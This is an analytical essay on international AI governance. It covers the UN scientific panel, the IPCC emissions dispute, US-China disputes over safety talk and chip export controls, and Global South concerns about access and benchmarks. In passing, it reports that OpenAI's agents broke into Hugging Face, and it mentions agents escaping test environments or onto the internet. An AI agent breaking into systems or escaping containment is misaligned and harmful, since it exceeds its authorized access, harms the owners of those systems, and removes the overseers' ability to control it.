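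The panel also finds that a few firms and countries hold most of the power over AI. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China has 15%, and everyone else has 10%. Private companies produced 91% of the notable models of 2025. According to UN figures that the panel cites, 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, take no part in major discussions of AI governance.

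The panel also finds benefits, mostly from tools built for one job and used where other services already work. An AI system has helped screen more than 600,000 people in India for an eye disease caused by diabetes, but it prevented blindness because a care network treated the patients it found. Translation software for Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, has turned "antibiotics" into "insecticides". A panel of only frontier-model specialists might have missed both cases.

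### How the panel handles disagreement

The panel describes its mandate as documenting both consensus and disagreement among scientists. It does this best on the economy, where a minister can learn what economists disagree about and why. One estimate puts AI's contribution to productivity over ten years at under 1%, while others put the gain in economic output over that period at 5% to 7%. In one scenario of full automation, output rises about tenfold but wages fall sharply. The panel explains that the forecasts differ because they rest on different assumptions about how fast firms adopt AI and whether new kinds of work appear. It also reports that employment among young American workers in exposed jobs fell by roughly 15% in relative terms, while Danish data show almost no effect.

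Disagreement within the panel is harder to see. According to a disclaimer, the text represents "a broad consensus" and no member has to endorse every point. The panel doesn't say which points members disputed, or how many objected. At the launch, Ressa called the findings "the minimum we all agree on", a stronger claim than the disclaimer's. She added that the most contested findings had needed the most evidence and negotiation. If so, members probably weakened or cut some warnings, and possibly some reassurances, to reach agreement. The British request for published procedures was meant to make such compromises visible.

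The report doesn't always keep to description either. It says that companies need legal incentives to build safer systems. Its chapter on human rights says regulators should shift from moderating content to controlling the design of the systems that spread it, and calls this the "most urgent governance shift required". Someone could accept all of the panel's evidence that design choices make AI more persuasive and still oppose this shift, for instance because they fear giving governments power over how people receive news. By the earlier test for a value judgment, the call for this shift is therefore a recommendation, regardless of the panel's mandate.

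A milder example is the panel's statement that governments, scientists and developers need a more permanent place to talk, and that a platform based at the UN is "one promising option". This may be correct, but a UN body is recommending a larger role for the UN less than five months after the United States accused the organization of overreach.

### Turning findings into policy on the first day

Officials drew conclusions from the report at once. At the launch, Secretary-General António Guterres said that its "single lesson" was that governments and people will have less say the longer AI advances without shared rules. "Do not wait," he told governments, according to the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026). He then left the room out of respect for the panel's independence. His technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said in a United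 Nations press release (2026) that AI would not close divides by itself and that the benefits go to places that already have institutions, skills and data.

Gill was mostly summarizing, but Guterres went further than the panel. The panel describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments can act on weak evidence or wait until acting may be too late. It doesn't say which mistake is worse. Guterres told governments not to wait, so he chose to risk a false alarm rather than a missed danger. That is a judgment, not a scientific finding, and he is entitled to make it because advising governments is part of his job.

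At the launch, a journalist asked the co-chairs why they hadn't recommended an international body to examine models before release. Bengio answered that recommendations would politicize the panel's work and damage its ability to supply evidence. He said that truth and preferences are different things, and that mixing them distorts the truth. He cited the political wrangling over the summaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as an example.

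### How the climate panel lost its figures

The IPCC has a similar rule that its reports should be relevant to policy but never prescribe it. Unlike the AI panel, the IPCC consists of governments. Scientists write the long reports, and government delegates then approve each summary for policymakers line by line. The Group of 77 and China wanted a similar structure for AI.

In April 2014, delegates met in Berlin to approve the summary of a report on how to limit climate change. The scientists' draft included figures showing emissions for countries grouped by income. Much of the recent growth in emissions came from upper-middle-income countries, including China. Several governments objected, and the figures were removed from the summary but stayed in the longer report.

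The figures were accurate, but the grouping mattered because of the climate talks then under way. The 1992 climate treaty put most of the obligations on a fixed list of developed countries. A chart by income suggests a different division, in which fast-growing economies might have to do more. A chart of all emissions since the industrial revolution would shift attention back to Europe and North America, and a chart of emissions per person would give another result. The data don't determine which chart ministers should see.

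In *Science* that July, people who had worked on the report disagreed about the episode. In *Getting Serious About Categorizing Countries*, David Victor, Reyer Gerlagh and Giovanni Baiocchi regretted the loss and argued for better ways of grouping countries. In *Political Implications of Data Presentation*, Navroz Dubash, Marc Fleurbaey and Sivan Kartha argued that the choice of categories had political implications the scientists needed to take seriously, and did not accept that politicians had simply suppressed science. Ottmar Edenhofer, who had co-chaired the mitigation report, and Jan Minx compared scientists to mapmakers and policymakers to navigators.

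Dubash and his colleagues better explain why the dispute arose, but that doesn't mean deleting the figures was right. The summary could have shown emissions by income, per person and over time, side by side, so that readers could see how much the results depend on the grouping. Instead, the delegates removed the figures, which hid both the data and the disagreement.

The resolution gives no government a right to approve the UN AI panel's text, so the United States, which voted against the panel, couldn't strike out the sentence about its 75% share of computing power. But no government has accepted that sentence either, whereas states that approve an IPCC summary line by line find it harder to disown later. The Assembly also has indirect power over the AI panel. Members serve three-year terms, the panel depends partly on voluntary donations, and the Assembly may decide whether to continue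 it when it reviews the 2024 agreement. Members who want the panel to survive therefore have a reason to avoid offending too many governments.

### Mapping several routes

Edenhofer and the philosopher Martin Kowarsch proposed a different way to advise governments in their 2015 paper *Cartography of Pathways*. They doubt that politicians can first choose the goals and then ask scientists for the means, which is roughly the division that Bengio described. Following the philosopher John Dewey, they argue that people find out what a goal is worth to them partly by learning what it would take to reach it. A country may want to cut emissions quickly until it learns that its plan requires huge plantations on land that now grows food.

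They therefore want scientists to map several policy routes. Each route combines a goal, the means of reaching it and the likely consequences, including side effects, and the scientists state the value assumptions behind it. The public and its representatives compare the routes and may revise their goals as well as their methods. The scientists then update the map. Because they don't pick a route, they stay within a non-prescriptive mandate while acknowledging that their work involves values.

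The AI panel has already collected material for one such map, a comparison of closed and open-weight models. On one route, governments would keep the most dangerous models closed. Developers could then watch for misuse and cut off attackers, but countries without their own models would depend on foreign companies that could cut them off too. On another route, developers would release the models openly. A hospital in Senegal could adapt one and keep its patients' data at home, but an attacker could strip out the safeguards. On a third route, a group of countries might pool money and computing power to build a model they control together, which would take longer and cost much more.

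The first route makes sense if preventing misuse matters more than independence, and the second if independence matters more. The third makes sense if independence is worth a long wait and a high cost. The panel reports most of these facts, but in separate sections, and it doesn't list the value assumptions together. If it did, ministers in Nairobi and Washington could use the same page to defend opposite decisions.

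Someone still has to decide which routes the map includes, and Schattschneider's warning about the power to define alternatives applies here. A map with only the closed and open routes would make a jointly owned model look impossible. The panel could reduce the problem by asking governments and outside groups to suggest routes before it starts, and by listing the routes it left out and why. That would take longer than a month and a half. It might also annoy governments more than a plain recommendation, which they can easily reject, because voters could see from the map the likely drawbacks of their own government's route.

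## The Chinese suspicion that safety talk serves containment

Many Chinese officials and commentators suspect that American warnings about AI serve containment, an effort to hold back a rival state's technological and economic rise. Even a fair account of the policy options won't persuade a minister who thinks a rival wrote it to slow his country down.

Chinese skeptics can accept that the warnings about AI are sincere and still suspect that a slowdown would serve containment. The most prominent calls for restraint come from American companies, which are ahead, and some of the people making them also want Washington to keep advanced chips away from China. If every country slowed down while the chip limits stayed in place, the United States would keep its lead, and China would have agreed to this in the name of safety.

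For example, suppose American developers are eight months ahead and both sides advance at the same speed. CAISI, the US testing center, put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about that far behind. If both sides halve their speed, the gap in ability stays the same, but Chinese developers now need 16 months to reach the current American level. Chip limits that slow them further would make the wait longer.

The result depends on the kind of slowdown, though. Governments could instead agree on a ceiling, so that nobody trains a model above a certain level until safeguards exist. American developers would reach the ceiling and stop, and Chinese developers would catch up eight months later if they kept their old pace. So a Chinese negotiator who fears being stuck in second place has a reason to ask for a ceiling, but not to refuse all talk of restraint.

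### Amodei's essay and the replies from Beijing

The best evidence so far for this suspicion came from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on September 12, 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. It called for AI companies to admit independent evaluators and for companies in democratic countries to coordinate their pace, with the whole world eventually doing the same.

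Amodei also asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*), and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese companies' remote use of data centers abroad. He warned that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world", but conceded that pacing AI globally "will require cooperation with China" (Los Angeles Times, *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development*).

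The two requests are connected. Kumari (2026) points out in *AI slow down* that Amodei acknowledges the size of the American lead limits how far democracies can slow down by themselves. If American developers went at half speed and Chinese developers continued at full speed, an eight-month lead would last 16 months. If chip limits also cut Chinese speed by a quarter, it would last 32 months. Amodei's plan therefore relies on holding China back to give democracies more time to slow down. Beijing has good reason to object to that, but Amodei said it openly, so his essay is a poor example of safety language hiding an interest.

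The state-run newspaper Global Times replied the next day. Its editorial writers called the essay a "Cold War playbook" and said its true agenda was to curb China's AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", according to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*. They also warned that shutting China out would increase "risks of loss of control in global AI development", so they accepted one of the dangers Amodei wanted to prevent but rejected his remedy.

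Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun was milder when asked about the essay on September 14. He said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance and that all parties should work together. In the quoted reply, he did not deny that advanced AI is dangerous.

Chen Yixin, who heads the Ministry of State Security, published an article in the magazine *China Cyberspace* that same weekend. The Insider, a Russian outlet summarizing a Washington Post report, quotes him as writing that some countries use talk of protecting national security to restrict other states' access to advanced technology. Chen probably wrote the article before Amodei's essay appeared, since it came out only a day later, in a magazine published under China's internet regulator. It is therefore better evidence of a settled view than of a response to Amodei, which is how The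 Insider presents it.

China's Commerce Ministry was meanwhile arguing with Washington about distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers. A few days before Amodei's essay, the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation of models such as Claude and GPT. The ministry called the claims groundless, said many AI companies use the technique, and accused the United States of seeking a "monopoly of the AI industry". These answers are consistent only if the ministry was denying malice and not the copying itself. Companies commonly distill their own models into smaller ones, but the dispute is about distilling a competitor's.

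An American company can describe distillation as theft or as a way for dangerous abilities to spread without the original safeguards. Both may be accurate, so distillation is one of the hardest cases in which to separate safety from commercial advantage.

American critics had the opposite suspicion, that slowing AI would help China. President Trump called efforts to slow AI a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, according to WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Leavy (2026) made a similar charge in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Some of the people keenest on beating China thus didn't see Amodei's plan as a way to contain it. But they objected to the slowdown, while Beijing objected mainly to the chip limits, so both sides could be right about the part they opposed.

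Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk broadly endorsed the essay but did not address its requests about China, according to TVN24's *Chiny wbrew trendowi. "Sianie strachu"*.

### One dialogue with two names

The two governments had already tried to discuss AI risk at a meeting in Geneva on May 14, 2024. In separate published accounts, the Americans said they had raised concerns about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had taken a stern position on American restrictions. The chip limits therefore came up at a meeting that Washington had said was about risk and safety.

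Tarun Chhabra, then a White House official, co-led the American delegation in Geneva. He later joined Anthropic and testified for the company in the Senate in December 2025. Chhabra (2025) said that access to advanced chips and the tools for making them was the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let the Chinese Communist Party close the gap. A Chinese diplomat who had met him in Geneva might understandably think that safety talks and chip limits were one policy. But officials often move to companies whose views they already share, and his career doesn't show that the Geneva talks were insincere.

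Talks resumed in September 2026, when the two countries held their first AI dialogue under their trade consultation mechanism, which China's Commerce Ministry announced on September 24, according to Yicai's *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下 双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026). Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the dialogue, UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports. Both men also negotiate over tariffs, so either side has an obvious opportunity to trade a concession on AI for one on farm goods.

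After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the US and Chinese governments published matching announcements that used different terms, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a communication channel for "SI incidents". China's State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and wants to replace it, and that the White House said both sides had agreed to use "super intelligence".

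The difference could cause practical trouble. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human, whereas the Trump administration uses it for AI in general. A hospital chatbot failing across a province would be an AI incident, but an official using the researchers' definition would not think to report it as an SI incident. Berkowitz noted that neither government had made clear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each would have to tell the other. For now, the lack of a clear definition of a reportable incident matters more than the choice of name.

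A reporter asked Guo whether the new dialogue meant China was moving toward the American model of governance. He answered that the United Nations should remain the main channel and that China was also willing to keep talking to Washington, according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026).

In a speech on November 10, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, and that they should have "no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Exchanging test methods is highly technical for diplomacy, and it would be useful to both countries even if each assumed the worst about the other's motives.

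The state newspaper China Daily replied with an editorial two days later. *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026) welcomed the dialogue but said Washington was contradicting itself by urging cooperation while restricting technology exports. It also said the United States should not politicize technical issues. This technical framing benefited China because it implied that only the country restricting chip sales was acting politically. Selling the most powerful chips is as political as withholding them, because either decision distributes power.

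On November 16, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Washington announced new limits to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in overseas data centers. Beijing threatened countermeasures the next day. The limits were close to what Amodei had requested in September, but he deserves little credit for them because the House of Representatives had already passed a bill on remote access in January.

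According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Beijing's account of the November 19 meeting included calls for more coordination on AI safety and for human control of the technology, but did not mention the chip restrictions. This is some evidence that Chinese leaders can discuss safety while the restrictions are in force, though they may have postponed the complaint to keep the summit friendly.

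Bessent said afterward that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. He told CNBC that this had "nothing to do with competition", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But no written statement after the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. When Xi and President Biden agreed in November 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, both governments put it in writing. The military AI agreement is much weaker because it was only spoken and only one side has described it.

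The governments scheduled the next round of the dialogue for November 27. Three days earlier, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri suggested in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the two sides should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. On December 1, the Pentagon's policy chief, Elbridge Colby, denied the containment charge, saying "We are not pursuing the strangulation of China," but insisted on a favorable balance of power in the Indo-Pacific, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). This is unlikely to reassure Beijing, since a balance that favors the United States requires China to stay behind in some respect.

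### Defining risk as a contest

Dong Ting, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, had published a more general version of the suspicion a year earlier, in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (2025). She asks why experts keep agreeing that AI threatens everyone while their countries keep competing, and answers that defining AI risk has itself become a form of competition.

She argues that governments usually identify a danger and then design rules for it. They can measure a nuclear blast or the indicators of climate change. With AI, nobody can prove to everyone's satisfaction whether the greatest risk is unemployment, discrimination or a takeover by machines, so each party promotes the definition that suits it. Americans talk about existential risk from frontier models, which makes Silicon Valley's companies both the source of the danger and indispensable partners in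 controlling it. Europeans talk about trustworthy AI, which builds on their experience of regulating data. Dong finds that companies do the same, choosing safety benchmarks that favor their own methods.

She also applies the argument to China, which is unusual for an article in China Daily. She describes Beijing's claim that AI safety is a "global public good" as a narrative that challenges Western dominance.

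Her contrast with climate change is too simple, because the fight over the climate panel's emissions figures shows that good measurements don't end this kind of competition. She also exaggerates when she says that people now construct risk narratives first and deduce the technical threats from them. For example, people didn't need a narrative to discover that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July 2026.

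Dong still accepts that the danger is real. "Acknowledging construction doesn't mean denying reality," she writes, and she thinks technical research and safeguards are essential under any definition. If American officials made cyberattacks their top AI risk because American companies sell the best defenses, their motive would be selfish, but Chinese power stations would still be vulnerable.

Dong concludes that the world needs competing "governance laboratories" instead of one agreement. This could work well for copyright rules, where a country that chooses badly mostly harms itself, but it works poorly for an engineered pathogen or an AI agent that escapes onto the internet, because one country's failure harms others too.

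*AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (Xiao, 2026), published by the same Tsinghua center, bases its case for cooperation on those cross-border dangers. Xiao Qian's most original point is that as AI systems become harder to understand, a government may struggle to tell a malfunction from a deliberate attack. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese ministry, Beijing would have had to decide quickly whether an American company had lost control of a test or Washington had ordered an intrusion. A communication channel would help even if Beijing thought every American safety speech was propaganda, because it would be useful precisely when the two sides don't trust each other.

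Xiao reports that Chinese and American experts have kept meeting in unofficial "Track II" dialogues on loss of control, cyberattacks and biological risks. She argues that Washington should stop treating every aspect of AI governance as a matter of containment, but asks for no matching change from Beijing. This omission weakens her explanation of why cooperation is hard, but not her argument that it would help both countries.

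### What the chip limits are for

The United States justified its main limits on chip exports to China with reasons that don't depend on a model escaping human control. This counts against the suspicion that Americans need safety talk to justify holding China back. The Commerce Department introduced the controls in October 2022, before ChatGPT came out and a year before the Bletchley summit. It said China used such chips for advanced weapons and human rights abuses. A few weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips.

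The separation is clearer still under the Trump administration. It dropped "safety" from the name of its testing center, and the president rejects calls for a slowdown, but it tightened the limits in November. It also lets China buy a second-tier Nvidia chip, the H200, under license, which would be odd if the policy were to deny China everything. Bessent said there had been few Chinese orders.

Anthropic is a different matter, because it presents safety and the chip limits together.

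| Who supports the limits | What they say the limits are for | What they say about safety |
|---|---|---|
| The Biden administration in 2022 | Keeping chips out of Chinese weapons and surveillance | Not part of the justification |
| Bessent in 2026 | Keeping American laboratories ahead | The lead is the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models |
| Amodei and Anthropic | Keeping democracies ahead | A lead gives democracies room to slow down |

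Amodei wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in January 2025 that DeepSeek's success made the controls "even more existentially important". He told ChinaTalk soon afterward that supporting them and worrying about an AI race "aren't really opposed", because he feared a race between equally matched countries. The remedies in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* included chip controls, transparency laws and mandatory disclosures, according to Quartz. In two published scenarios for 2028, Anthropic also says democracies must lead in AI and should "decide not to make it easier for the CCP to catch up".

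Anyone in Beijing who sees Amodei's plan as an attempt to keep China behind is right. The remaining dispute is whether the plan makes people safer. Amodei could be right that two evenly matched rivals would cut corners on safety, since pausing would let the other get ahead. But a country that thinks its rival means to stay ahead permanently also has a reason to rush and little incentive to reveal its accidents. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on frontier safety would look like if Washington also restricts China's access to computing power. Amodei's plan depends on an answer, because its last step is a global agreement that China would have to join.

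Anthropic would benefit commercially if its Chinese competitors had fewer chips. It has also given up some business by banning companies whose majority owners are in China from using its models, wherever those companies operate. But the ban also makes it harder to distill Anthropic's models, so it doesn't prove that the company is disinterested.

### Whether Chinese experts share the fears

Many Chinese experts with no stake in American AI companies take the danger seriously, which would be surprising if those companies had invented it for their own benefit. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces Chinese concern about AI safety to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s, well before the chip limits, based on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language sources. Some of those scientists' successors and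 allies now belong to the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025 as China's counterpart to the Western safety institutes. Its leading figures include Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award in computer science, and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister.

Singer and colleagues think these experts are genuinely worried about catastrophe. They are less sure about the state, which probably supports the association mainly to take part in global discussions. The association represents China abroad and advises the government but, unlike the American and British institutes, doesn't appear set up to test models. The word order in its name also depends on the audience, with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese.

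Singer and colleagues say that the Bletchley summit and an American-organized statement on extinction risk made AI safety a more legitimate subject in China. Chinese experts' concern therefore isn't fully independent confirmation of the Western warnings, but it does show that people with good reason to watch for an American trick have examined the arguments and found them convincing.

Ordinary readers get a selective version of those arguments. For AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026), a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI collected 61 mainland Chinese articles and posts about four Western essays on advanced AI. Of these, 85% took no position on the essay they described, though many conveyed the essays' warnings with urgency. Coverage of Amodei's January essay probably reached more than a million readers.

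Only 43% of the sources mentioned competition between the United States and China, a central theme of all four essays. For Amodei's essay, the figure was 18%. A financial news site translated nearly all of his essay but cut the paragraph that singled out the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. Another translator replaced "CCP" with "large state entities". The study attributes this to choices by writers and editors, since the originals are freely available in China.

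The January coverage is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because a neutral summary isn't an endorsement and the sympathetic readers often never saw the passages that looked most like containment. In September, state media instead emphasized Amodei's requests about chips. Still, the January coverage shows that the warning about losing control of AI makes sense to a Chinese audience when editors leave out the geopolitics.

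Chen, the security minister, has mostly different fears. According to TVN24, he wrote that hostile forces use AI for propaganda that threatens China's political system, and he named Claude and an OpenAI hacking model as new dangers to cybersecurity. He also called for faster work on a system for preventing AI security risks. Because *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", a Chinese official can endorse "AI safety" with Chen's concerns in mind while an American hears a promise about runaway models.

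A warning can be correct even if it serves whoever gives it. Suppose a Chinese official thinks there is a 5% chance that a new kind of model is dangerous. If she believes Anthropic would warn about it whether or not it was dangerous, she learns nothing from the warning and should stay at 5%. If she thinks the company would be twice as likely to warn about a dangerous model as a safe one, she should raise her estimate to about 9.5%. Her suspicion is a reason to discount what Anthropic says and to ask Chinese laboratories to run their own tests, but it isn't evidence that the model is safe, so her estimate shouldn't fall below 5% in either case.

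### China as the provider of a public good

Beijing's claim that AI safety is a global public good deserves the same scrutiny. A public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can easily be kept from using. A method for stopping agents from escaping a test environment comes close, because a laboratory in Shanghai can use it without depriving one in San Francisco. Chips and seats on the committee that writes the standards don't qualify, because when one party holds a chip or a seat, others can't have it. The claim is persuasive because it is obviously right about safety methods, but it can also make a refusal to sell chips sound like a refusal to share safety.

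Chinese officials were already combining calls for safety with calls for access to technology in October 2023, when Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before the Bletchley summit. The initiative called for risk-based testing and human control of AI, and opposed exclusive blocs and the use of technological monopolies to disrupt supply chains. The United States had tightened its chip limits within a day of the announcement, though Chinese officials must have drafted the text earlier. Like Amodei, Beijing combines its safety proposals with a position on chip limits, but it wants them ended.

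In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. He proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which would probably be based in Shanghai. China presents it as a way for countries, especially developing ones, to cooperate on innovation and governance. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in July 2026.

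China gains from this too. The country that proposes an organization and offers to host it has a large say over its first agenda, which is the power Schattschneider described. Guo said the UN should be the main channel, but China now also has a separate organization and a bilateral dialogue. Neither fact makes the organization useless. China's interest in leading developing countries is no more disqualifying than Anthropic's interest in selling Claude, and those countries may join because the organization offers them something that the American-led forums don't.

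China's practice at home is a better test of the framing than motive. The regulator that approves Chinese chatbots checks their answers against the Party's view of national unity, which nobody outside China needs as a public good. Several members of the Chinese safety association do useful work by testing models for dangerous abilities, such as advising users on how to make toxic chemicals, but Singer and colleagues found that the nature and quality of this work were sometimes unclear. If those institutions published their methods and results in enough detail for foreign scientists to check, China would be supplying the public good it describes, without needing American chips.

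## Development priorities in the Global South

Governments in the Global South, meaning developing countries, have complaints about AI safety that apply even if nobody wants to hold them back. A health minister in Malawi could accept that frontier models are dangerous, and that the people warning about them are honest, and still object. Many of her patients have no internet connection, let alone AI, and lists of AI risks tend to leave out this lack of access. Safety rules that foreign governments wrote for foreign models may add to her costs. Developers may never have checked whether their chatbot works for patients who don't speak English.

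Each of these complaints needs its own evidence, even though people often group them under the word "inclusion". The minister could be right about one and wrong about another.

### Going without AI

*The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026) counts about 260 data centers in Africa, less than 6% of the American total. It also reports that 93% of people in high-income countries use the internet, compared with about 27% in low-income ones. The number of data centers is a crude measure of access to computing power, because one large center can outweigh dozens of small ones and a country can rent capacity abroad, but the gap in data centers is too wide for these factors to fully explain.

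The access argument treats this gap as a harm in its own right. *The global south demands a voice on AI at India summit* (Davison, 2026) describes, for example, FarmerChat, an AI assistant run by the nonprofit Digital Green that gives smallholder farmers spoken advice in 15 languages. A farmer who has no connection, or who speaks none of those languages, gets no advice and may lose a crop. A risk report won't include that loss, because no AI system caused it.

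Whether this is a harm *from AI* depends on what her situation is compared with. If nothing else changes, she is no worse off than before FarmerChat existed. If farmers elsewhere use AI to grow more and the price of her crop falls, AI has hurt her even though she has never used it. Only the price fall clearly fits Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition of AI safety, which covers harms from developing and deploying AI systems.

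Calling lack of access to AI a risk matters less to a regulator than to readers of a report. When a regulator decides whether to restrict a model, the benefits that poorer countries would forgo already count as part of the harm from a false alarm. A regulator who forgets them will restrict models too readily, whether or not anyone calls lack of access a risk. Readers of a report, however, see only what it lists. In 2026, for example, the *International AI Safety Report* dropped its section on the global gap in AI research.

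### Paying for safeguards against other people's models

A country that built none of the leading AI models can reasonably ask why it should pay to make them safe. The UN panel found that most of these models are American or Chinese. Cai and Guan report that private investors put $344.7 billion into AI in 2025, and that 83% of it went to the United States.

Cai and Guan cite Cambodia as an example of a country in a weak position. Foreign companies run most of its AI market, and its suppliers decide the technical standards and where the data goes. It ranks 118th in the world for government readiness to use AI. A country like this tends to copy its rules from abroad, and they warn that it may have to pay to comply before it has any industry of its own. They think it needs cheap tools it can share with its neighbors more than sophisticated rules it can't enforce.

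Without an estimate of what compliance would cost a Cambodian hospital or ministry, the size of the burden is unknown. It also depends heavily on the rule. A duty to test frontier models before release falls on the developers, and affects Cambodia only if they raise their prices or delay the product. A rule that every hospital using AI must keep detailed risk files would burden the Cambodian hospital directly. A ban on releasing open-weight models could hurt Cambodia most, since adapting a free model is one of the few affordable ways to build something local, although the hospital would still have to pay for chips and engineers to run it.

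The argument is therefore a weak objection to testing requirements for large developers, but a much stronger one to paperwork for small users. It also concerns who should pay. A country can suffer badly from a danger it did nothing to create, so someone else having built the model is no reason to go without the safeguard.

### Tests that miss what people mean

Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) transcribes a session in New Delhi where Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation, who comes from Malawi, gave an example of testing that doesn't fit how people speak. Suppose a pregnant woman tells a health chatbot that her waters have broken, which means she should go to a clinic. Translated word for word from the local language, her message says that she has thrown away water. A model tested mainly in English could miss the emergency,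 even if it translated each word correctly.

At the same session, Chenai Chair, of the Masakhane African Language Hub, said that Africa has more than 2,000 documented languages and that her organization was building good datasets for 50 of them. Picking a widely spoken language doesn't solve the problem either because, as she pointed out, people in Nairobi and Mombasa speak Kiswahili very differently.

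Tests of AI models can be foreign in content as well as in language. Okolo (2025), in *Re-envisioning AI safety through global majority perspectives*, objects that TruthfulQA, a common test of whether models repeat falsehoods, relies on knowledge of American law, politics and culture. She suggests adding exams from elsewhere, such as the West African school-leaving exam and Thailand's medical licensing exam. She also reports that African researchers write less than 0.05% of the papers at AI conferences, so they have few chances to object while colleagues are designing a test.

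This complaint meets the conditions for calling a technical decision political. Developers could have tested the chatbot with Malawian mothers, who bear the loss if developers don't. No company can test in 2,000 languages, so somebody has to decide which come first, and people can reasonably disagree about the order. Ranking them by number of speakers, by medical need or by expected revenue would give three different lists. Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy, told the session that "benchmarks are not neutral" and that a handful of institutions shouldn't decide which harms to measure.

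But the speakers mostly gave examples of what could go wrong. Sibande didn't say that a chatbot had missed a real emergency, or how often one would. Chair described a farming tool whose male voice might make matters worse where violence against women is common, but the real case behind the example was an internet project. These examples are good reasons to run the tests, but they don't show how large the problem is.

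### The 2024 resolution on capacity-building

The UN General Assembly took up the access argument in resolution 78/311, which it adopted without a vote on July 1, 2024. China introduced the resolution, according to JURIST's *UN General Assembly adopts draft resolution to bridge AI gap* (2024). China Daily's *UNGA adopts China-proposed resolution on global AI cooperation* (2024) reports that more than 140 countries co-sponsored it.

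In the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), member states resolve to narrow the AI gap between and within countries. They encourage governments that can afford it to train people, share knowledge and transfer technology "on mutually agreed terms". They treat safety as compatible with these goals, stating that AI should be safe, secure and trustworthy throughout its life cycle, and they repeatedly call for respect for human rights. Like the later resolution on the UN's scientific panel, this one excludes military uses.

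Two passages are especially useful to China: a statement of concern that actions contrary to international law could hinder AI development, and a call for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment". Neither mentions American chip limits, but a Chinese diplomat could cite both against them.

The resolution provides no money. It requests a report from the secretary-general on developing countries' difficulties, to be written "within existing resources", and General Assembly resolutions of this kind aren't binding. Cai and Guan see this as part of a pattern in which developing countries have the most say in forums like the Assembly, which have wide legitimacy but little power, and the least say in the technical standards bodies and export-control arrangements whose decisions companies have to follow.

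### What governments signed in New Delhi

In February 2026, India hosted the AI Impact Summit, the first in the series of AI summits that began at Bletchley Park to be held in a developing country. Its declaration says that AI's promise "is best realized only when its benefits are shared by humanity" (AI Impact Summit, 2026). It covers access to AI resources, economic growth, security, science, social empowerment, skills and energy efficiency.

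The words "safety", "risk", "harm" and "rights" do not appear in the summit's declaration. In one short section, the signatories recognize the importance of security, "industry-led voluntary measures", "technical solutions" and policies that leave room for innovation, as well as a "Trusted AI Commons", a shared collection of tools and benchmarks. So although the summit moved away from the Bletchley agenda, its declaration still treats danger mainly as a job for engineers and companies. The initiatives it lists are all voluntary, and the signatories merely "take note" of most of them.

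Eighty-six countries and two international organizations were the first to endorse the New Delhi Declaration on AI, according to Deccan Chronicle's *88 Countries Endorse New Delhi Declaration on AI* (2026). IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reports that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala brought the total to 91 within days. The total reached 92 by March. The United States, China, Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel all signed.

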